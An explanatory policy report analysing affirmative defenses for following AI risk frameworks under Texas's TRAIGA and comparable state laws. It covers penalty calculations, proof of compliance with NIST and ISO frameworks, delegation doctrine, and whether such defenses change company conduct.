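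The TRAIGA defense also does not apply to suits under Texas's biometric law. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* explains that this law generally requires informed consent before a company captures or uses biometric identifiers for commercial purposes. TRAIGA exempts much AI training from this requirement, but not the use of a system to identify a specific person. A gym whose door camera scans the faces of visitors as well as members could break the law unintentionally. If the gym's own test finds the mistake, it has a defense under TRAIGA, but the attorney general can sue under the biometric law instead, where the maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation.

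### A clinic that did not tell its patients

Suppose a private clinic starts using AI to help read X-rays but forgets to update the forms it gives new patients. The attorney general sends a notice and later sues. The court finds that the missed disclosure is a single violation that continued for 30 days and is uncurable because treatment has already begun.

The lowest penalty is $80,000 plus 30 days at $2,000, or $140,000. The highest is $200,000 plus 30 days at $40,000, or $1.4 million. These totals assume that the two amounts are added together. The act joins them with "and", which supports that reading, but a judge might decide that the daily amount is the whole penalty for a continuing violation. The range would then be $60,000 to $1.2 million. The act also does not specify when the days start to count. The introduced bill applied the daily fine to companies that continued after being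 found in violation, which would usually mean fewer days.

The number of violations matters even more. If the court counted each of 400 patients as a separate violation and found all of them uncurable, it would have to impose at least $32 million, before any daily amounts. If it found them curable, the minimum would be $4 million.

The clinic's best chance is to cure the violation. If it informs its patients, corrects the forms and sends its statement within 60 days of the notice, it owes nothing, provided that late disclosure counts as a cure. The attorney general might argue that a missed deadline cannot be cured, in which case the clinic would need the defense. The result would then depend on how the clinic first learned of the problem, whether it followed a framework, and how the court read the clause. The table assumes a single violation, penalties that add up, and a court that does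 not treat the state's notice as feedback.

| How the clinic learned of the problem | Followed a framework? | Condition covers internal review only | Condition covers all four routes | Framework is enough by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient complained to the clinic, or a trial run of check-in revealed it | No | Nothing | $140,000 to $1.4 million | Nothing |
| Internal review | No | $140,000 to $1.4 million | $140,000 to $1.4 million | $140,000 to $1.4 million |
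| Internal review | Yes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The attorney general's notice | Yes | $140,000 to $1.4 million | $140,000 to $1.4 million | Nothing |

The framework matters to the clinic even on the reading closest to the text, because internal review is the only route that clearly requires a framework, and a routine review of paperwork is more likely than a red-team exercise to find a missing notice. The clinic would do better to rely on the main NIST AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 than on the Profile, which has little to do with software that only flags possible fractures.

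A licensed clinic that avoids liability under the defense might still face sanctions. A state agency can impose them once a person "has been found in violation" of the act, and the agency could argue that this includes a case where a court finds a violation but excuses it under the defense. The clinic would answer that the defense is pointless if it protects a company from the penalty but not from losing its license, and that seems the better view.

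### Enforcement up to December 2026

No lawsuit under TRAIGA appears to have become public by early December 2026, so probably no court has chosen between the readings. The absence of a case means little so far, because even if a consumer had complained on 1 September and the attorney general had sent a notice the same day, the state could not have sued before 31 October. The attorney general could have acted earlier on information from other sources, but also has other laws to use.

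On 23 October 2026 Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under Texas's deceptive trade practices laws. The suit accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards fail to protect children and other users, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). Paxton is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and a court order to stop the chatbot from giving users tips on suicide and violence.

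TRAIGA prohibits AI systems that encourage suicide or violence, but only if the developer or deployer intends that result. Proving that a company made misleading claims about safety is easier than proving that it wanted its users to harm themselves. A claim under the deceptive trade practices laws also avoids TRAIGA's 60-day cure period and its discovery defense, which applies only to actions under TRAIGA's penalty section.

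A clarification would probably have to come from a court or the legislature. The act created a Texas Artificial Intelligence Council but does not allow it to adopt binding rules or guidance. The legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

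## Proving that a framework was followed, and whether such defenses change conduct

A company that relies on a framework defense has to prove that it followed the framework. Because the NIST AI RMF has no certificate and no pass mark, the company must prove this mostly with its own records.

### Proving a single item

Measure 2.11, the NIST subcategory on bias, calls for an organization to evaluate fairness and bias "as identified in the MAP function" and to document the results, according to the copy in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE 2.11*. The organization chooses the metric, the sample size and the disparity it will accept. Read literally, 2.11 does not require a landlord to evaluate racial bias if the landlord never listed it as a risk under Map.

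Suppose the landlord with the tenant-screening program did list it, and tested the program on 1,000 past applications from white applicants and 1,000 from Black applicants. The program rejected 100 white applicants and 200 Black applicants. The landlord compares the approval rates, 90% and 80%, using the four-fifths rule. Under this rule of thumb from 1978 federal employment guidelines, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Eighty divided by 90 is 89%, so the landlord records a pass. The attorney general instead compares rejection rates and tells the judge that the program rejected Black applicants twice as often. Both calculations are correct, and Measure 2.11 gives no basis for choosing between them.

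The landlord would want at least four kinds of record, and the state could attack each of them.

| Record | What it helps to prove | How the state could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| List of affected groups and possible harms | The landlord considered race before it chose its tests | The list omits a group or an obvious use of the program |
| Test plan with a metric and a threshold | The landlord set its standard before it saw the results | It changed the threshold later, or picked the metric that gave a pass |
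| Results for a named version of the software | Someone carried out the evaluation | The vendor has updated the program since |
| Minutes of the decision on the results | Managers responded to what the test found | They recorded the disparity and accepted it |

To use the defense in Colorado's 2024 act, a company had to be "otherwise in compliance" with one of the act's frameworks. "Otherwise" presumably meant that the violation itself did not count as noncompliance, since the defense would have been useless if it did. But "in compliance" still suggests complete performance, which is hard to define for a list from which organizations may choose. A cautious company would have kept a file on all 72 subcategories of the NIST framework, with a reason for each one it left out.

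The Texas phrase "substantially complies" is easier to meet. Texas courts generally hold that a party substantially complies with a rule if it meets the rule's essential requirements, so a missed training session should not defeat the defense. But NIST did not mark any item as essential. The attorney general could argue that bias testing is essential for a program that screens tenants, and that a company that skipped it did not substantially comply, whatever else it documented.

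The landlord might reply that it had a reason not to test. NIST's *Measure*, a page of the voluntary Playbook that accompanies the framework, allows for risks that an organization will not or cannot measure, as long as it documents them properly. A memo explaining why the landlord ran no test could therefore count as following the framework. Whether the memo persuades a judge would depend on the reason it gives. "We do not hold data on applicants' race" is a better reason than "the vendor told us the program was fair", though the state would ask why the landlord did not estimate race from other data.

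California's regulations on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, give some idea of how a court might weigh records of compliance with a framework. They treat anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a discrimination claim or defense, along with the testing's quality, recency, scope and results, and the employer's response to those results. A Texas judge would not have to apply these factors but would probably consider similar ones.

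A company that raises the defense may have to give up attorney-client privilege over its bias tests. Companies often have their lawyers commission these tests so that the privilege keeps the results confidential, but a company cannot normally rely on the favorable parts of a report in court and withhold the rest. If the privilege is lost, tenants who sue under other laws could ask for the same report.

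### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate adds

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is stronger evidence in one respect, because an outside auditor has looked at the records. The auditor usually starts by reading the documents that describe the management system, then checks whether staff follow them. The evidence includes risk assessments, internal audits, corrective actions and a "statement of applicability", in which the organization lists the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out the others.

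Auditors review samples of records. If the landlord's auditor asks how the company handles software updates and sees records of two updates that staff tested, those records support a finding that the procedure works. The sample may not include a third update that nobody tested, and the auditor does not normally run the program on applicants to see whom it rejects.

The standard leaves it to law, contracts or context to define which risks are unacceptable, as Dhiman explains, so even a perfect audit would not settle the main dispute. A company can therefore have a sound system for managing bias and still decide to accept a disparity.

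*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding kind of audit for the most capable AI models. Auditors would define their own metrics instead of only checking the company's, and would have access to non-public information. They would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. ISO auditors return only once a year, so a certificate is weak evidence of how the program treated applicants in a given month.

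### "Latest version" and "most recent version"

Colorado's 2024 act referred to the "latest version" of the NIST AI RMF, and TRAIGA refers to the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile. The legal test therefore changes whenever NIST publishes a new version, without a vote by the state legislature.

NIST's current revision follows the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST (2026) included the task in a March briefing, and in August NIST's website still listed a revised version as "in progress". NIST does not appear to have published a revised text by early December 2026. The latest version of the framework dates from January 2023, and the most recent Profile dates from July 2024.

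The revision could affect items that defendants rely on. If NIST deleted or narrowed Measure 2.11, a company could stop testing for bias and still follow the latest version, although discrimination would still be unlawful. The Action Plan's instruction concerns the main framework, but the Profile has sections on harmful bias, information integrity and environmental impacts, so NIST may well change it too.

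A new title for the Profile could cause a smaller problem, because TRAIGA identifies the document by its title, which begins with "Artificial Intelligence". NIST published a draft in November 2026 on attacks against AI systems that uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" throughout, in line with the White House order on terminology (NIST, 2026). A court would very likely accept a renamed revision as the most recent version of the same document, though a defendant might have to argue the point.

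Timing is harder because TRAIGA sets no transition period and does not specify whether the relevant date is that of the violation, the review or the lawsuit. If NIST publishes a new Profile on 1 March and a company's internal review finds a violation on 10 March, then under the act's plain words the company must substantially comply with a document that is nine days old. The company's best argument is that the old Profile, or the main NIST framework, still counts as "another" recognized framework. A company using Colorado's main option could not have argued this, because that option required the latest NIST text.

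### Can a legislature adopt a text that does not exist yet?

Some lawyers object on constitutional grounds to statutes that automatically adopt future versions of NIST's framework. State constitutions give the legislature the power to make law, and these lawyers argue that such a statute hands part of that power to people whom the state's voters did not elect and cannot remove.

The leading Texas case on delegating power to private bodies is *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997). The Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation, set up to fight a cotton pest, charge growers for the work. The court held that such delegations need closer scrutiny than delegations to public bodies. Among other things, it asked whether a state agency could review the private body's decisions, whether that body had a financial interest in them, and whether it could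 impose penalties.

NIST is a public agency with no stake in Texas lawsuits, so it does much better on this test than the foundation did. ISO is private, and its framework could qualify as "another" recognized framework. Neither body can charge or punish anyone in Texas. Their documents only describe one way to earn a defense, and a company that dislikes a new version can ignore it without breaking any rule. That difference from the foundation should be enough to save the provision.

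Colorado's courts have been fairly tolerant of delegation. In *Cottrell v. City and County of Denver* (1981), the Colorado Supreme Court asked whether statutory and administrative safeguards together protect people against uncontrolled discretion. A critic could point out that Colorado has no control over NIST's procedures. The critic could add that the state constitution expressly allows the legislature to define taxable income by reference to future federal law, which would be unnecessary if the legislature could always adopt future federal texts. Because the 2024 act was repealed, no court is likely to settle the delegation question for it.

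In Texas the objection may never come up, because the defendant wants the defense to be valid and the attorney general normally defends state laws. If a judge did find a problem, the mildest remedy would be to read the act as adopting the Profile that existed when the legislature passed it, which is still the current one.

### Ohio and Utah

Both states had earlier tried the same kind of defense for data breaches. Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, gives a business an affirmative defense if it created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. Recognized frameworks include NIST's cybersecurity framework, two of its more detailed catalogs, the ISO/IEC 27000 family and the CIS Controls, a set of security measures from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. The program must suit the size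 of the business, the sensitivity of its data, the cost of security tools and the money available for them.

The Ohio defense applies to tort claims that poor security led to a breach, but not to claims that the business broke a contract. It is therefore useful mainly against private plaintiffs, whereas the Colorado and Texas AI provisions apply only when the state sues. When one of the listed frameworks changes, Ohio gives a business a year to comply with the new version. That rule predates the Texas law by years and avoids its nine-day problem.

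Utah's Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act of 2021 is similar but not limited to torts, and it can also cover claims that a company responded badly to a breach or failed to notify people properly. A company can qualify without using an outside framework if its own security program is reasonable and meets the requirements listed in the statute. But it loses the defense if it actually knew of a threat and did not act within a reasonable time, and the threat then caused the breach. In an AI law, that kind of exception would deny the defense to the landlord who records a disparity and does nothing.

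There is little evidence on how either law works in practice. No widely reported case seems to have been decided on either defense. One likely reason is that breach suits often settle, or fail early because the plaintiffs cannot show an injury. A defense that depends on the details of a security program is hard to decide before both sides have exchanged evidence, and by then many companies would rather settle.

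No well-known study measures how many firms adopted a framework because of these laws, or whether those firms had fewer breaches afterwards. Such a study would be difficult. Ohio requires businesses to notify the people affected by a breach but not the attorney general, so the state has no complete list of breaches. Firms with better security may also detect more breaches, which would make their security look worse. Researchers would also have to separate large companies, which follow these frameworks anyway to satisfy customers and insurers, from small ones, whose behavior the law might change.

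Other legislatures have copied the idea without waiting for results. Texas did so in 2025 with Senate Bill 2610, which protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages after a breach. Its requirements increase with the size of the business, and one with 20 to 99 employees has to meet the most basic group of CIS Controls, which has 56 specific safeguards in the current edition. A judge can check those safeguards one by one, but nobody can check compliance with the NIST AI RMF in the same way.

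### Does the benefit change what companies do?

Supporters argue that companies avoid looking for problems when anything they find can be used against them, and that a defense gives them a reason to test and to fix what they find. Negligence law already gives them a weaker reason to do so. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards such as the NIST AI RMF can influence US courts without a new statute, because judges ask what a reasonable company would do. It cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was found negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though most tugs lacked one. The case also shows that a company can follow common practice and still lose, so an affirmative defense offers more certainty than following a standard under negligence law alone.

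The strength of the incentive depends on the penalty and the chance of a lawsuit. The Texas clinic faced at least $140,000 for a single missed disclosure. If the chance of a suit in a given year were 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a reliable defense would be worth about $2,800 a year, which would not pay for much of an internal review. At the $32 million minimum for 400 separate violations, the defense would be worth $640,000 a year, but few clinics could know in advance which penalty to assume.

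The Texas cure period further weakens the incentive to test early, because a company can save the cost of testing and wait for the state's notice when a violation is curable. The defense encourages early testing mainly for violations that the company could not cure in time.

Critics fear that companies will produce documents rather than safety. Kierans and colleagues favor more documentation but acknowledge this danger, citing research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. They propose that the next version of NIST's framework require companies to record their trade-offs and the reasons for them. Outsiders may also be poor judges of paperwork. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance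 market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous AI agents. The policyholders and the surveyed businesses are not the same companies, so the gap is only suggestive.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging the most dangerous systems by results instead of process. Developers would have to show a regulator that each major risk stays below a limit the regulator sets. The paper's illustrative limit for AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. Such limits would give the law a threshold for compliance, which the NIST framework lacks, but nobody can yet measure such a risk nearly that precisely. The idea is more practical for ordinary software. For example, a legislature could set a maximum disparity for tenant screening and protect landlords who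 test every quarter and stay under it.

The criticism about paperwork applies most to a defense that a company qualifies for by having a program, as in Ohio. It applies less to Colorado's 2024 version, under which a company with excellent records still had to find the violation and cure it. TRAIGA's drafters removed the cure requirement, the part most likely to help the people affected. The complaint that vague standards don't reliably protect anyone is harder to answer. A large company can pay to document its work on the framework's 72 subcategories and hire experts to defend it, while a small one may follow the framework sensibly and be unable to prove it.

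### Choices in other states

Virginia's legislature passed House Bill 2094 in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Under the bill, a high-risk system that conformed to the latest NIST AI RMF or to ISO/IEC 42001 would have been presumed to meet the bill's related requirements. Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, in force since 1 October 2026 on this point, makes explicit that using an automated system is no defense to a discrimination claim under state law, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The rule stops an employer from blaming the software, which is different from offering evidence of careful testing. Mills's article, which wrongly credits Colorado's new act with a NIST defense, also reports that California enacted Senate Bill 813 in 2026 and became the first state to certify independent organizations to verify AI companies' safety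 claims. As introduced in 2025, that bill would have given developers of certified models an affirmative defense in some injury suits.
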